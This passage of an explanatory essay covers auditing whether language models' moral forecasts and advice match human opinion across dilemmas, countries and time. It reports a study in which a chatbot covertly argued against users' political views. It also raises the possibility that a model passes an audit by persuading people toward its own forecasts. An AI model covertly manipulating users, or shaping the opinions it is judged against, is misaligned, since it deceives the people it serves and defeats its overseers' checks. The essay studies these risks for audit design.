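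The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between people's and models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The equal-shares row follows from the five levels of agreement if the dilemmas are spread evenly within each level; it isn't a result from the study.

| Method | All dilemmas | Most divided dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | about 25 | about 5 |
| Panel of models | 22 | 31 |
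| Dynamic Moral Profiling | 8 | 5 |

Overall, the panel was barely better than equal shares, and most individual models were no better or worse. The new method was much better overall, but on the most divided dilemmas, always predicting 50/50 would have done as well.

The improvement may also be too good to generalise. Two random samples of 32 people from the same population would differ by about 8 points on average across these dilemmas, so a model that sampled its 32 replies from the true shares could hardly have done better. Russo and colleagues built the value profiles from commenters' explanations in the same dataset, which may have given the method an advantage. An auditor would want to test it on new dilemmas with profiles built from other people's explanations.

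### Across countries and languages

Liu and colleagues compared models' answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the prompt named no country, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Other models showed a similar pattern. The average of all countries' answers matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did, though DeepSeek-R1 was closer for a few rich countries.

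A model's default answers can fail to match Egyptian opinion even if the model could predict that opinion when asked. Since naming the country or translating the prompt can change the score, an auditor should test the model with the prompts its users will use.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern for the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models' overall preferences closely match people's, but the models' answers follow those preferences almost without exception, while people are more evenly split. How well the models' judgments match people's also varies by language.

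Differences in a model's ratings between languages aren't evidence that it understands the countries where people speak them. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* compared 15 scenarios in which experience of local institutions should matter with nine in which it shouldn't. The models' ratings varied about as much between languages in both sets.

An auditor also cannot replace the survey by asking people whether they like the model's answers. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), speakers of 14 languages chose between morals that people and models had written for the same stories, and consistently preferred the models' versions. People can prefer a well-written moral that few of them would have thought of themselves.

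### Accurate forecasts and one-sided advice

An audit of a model's forecasts would not show whether its advice is consistent with them. For example, a model might correctly state that 60% of adults think it is wrong to read a partner's messages, then tell every user who asks for advice that doing so is plainly fine.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found a related mismatch in medical dilemmas. The study asked 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But most people would give the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. Extended reasoning brought most models'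 ratings of responsibility closer to people's, but didn't do the same for their decisions.

Random choice may well be the fairer policy, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, and the models were giving their own judgments, not forecasts. But anyone who had compared only the responsibility ratings would have expected the models to allocate kidneys much as people do.

The auditor can test advice separately by asking "Should I read my partner's messages?" in many new conversations, varying which answer the user leans towards. She would record what the model recommends and whether it mentions that people disagree. She could also show each reply to readers and ask them what share of adults they think would call the act wrong. If their average answer is 20% and the true share is 60%, the advice is misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Phrases like "most people" and "some people" need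 the same check. Khurana and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found that researchers seldom study whether models convey disagreement effectively to users.

### A target that moves

An audit describes opinion at one time. Liu and colleagues compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all three, and found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the most recent wave. Opinion can still change after a company trains a model, so a claim of calibration should include the date of the survey, and the auditor should repeat some questions later.

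Models can also change the opinions they predict. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. But the experiments used conversations that the researchers had arranged.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and, after a month, randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued covertly against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Other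 participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone. In the first five weeks, only a third of its users had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to prompt such conversations, but 40% of users still never had one. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks.

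If a tenth of a population had one openly persuasive conversation and each of them shifted by 21 points, the national share would move by about 2 points. An auditor comparing two surveys of 1,000 people each could easily miss this, since the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points near a 60/40 split. A company could also pass an audit because its model had persuaded people to agree with the model's forecasts. To rule this out, the auditor can collect people's answers before they see any forecast, and compare regular users of the model with people randomly assigned not to use it.

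### Choosing which questions to put to people

A company may want its model to forecast opinion on thousands of questions when it can afford to survey people on only a few hundred. Peer-prediction scores could help it choose which questions to survey people on. If one model's answer to a question predicts another model's answer unusually poorly, the question may be unclear or divisive, or one of the models may be wrong. The company could start with those questions.

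But even when the score is good, people still need to be sampled on the question, because models may all make the same mistake. Strimling and colleagues found that errors were correlated across all the models they tested. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, but the actual average was 6.4. If other models share an error like that, their answers will predict one another well even though they are wrong.

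A sensible design would therefore include questions that the scores didn't flag. Suppose the scores flag 100 of 2,000 questions, and the auditor surveys people on all of these and on 100 random questions from the rest. If the model's average error is 15 points on the flagged questions and 6 on the others, its estimated average error over all 2,000 is 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 6, or about 6.5 points. Averaging the 200 surveyed questions equally would give 10.5 and overstate the model's error. Without the random 100, the auditor would have no estimate for the other 95% of the questions.
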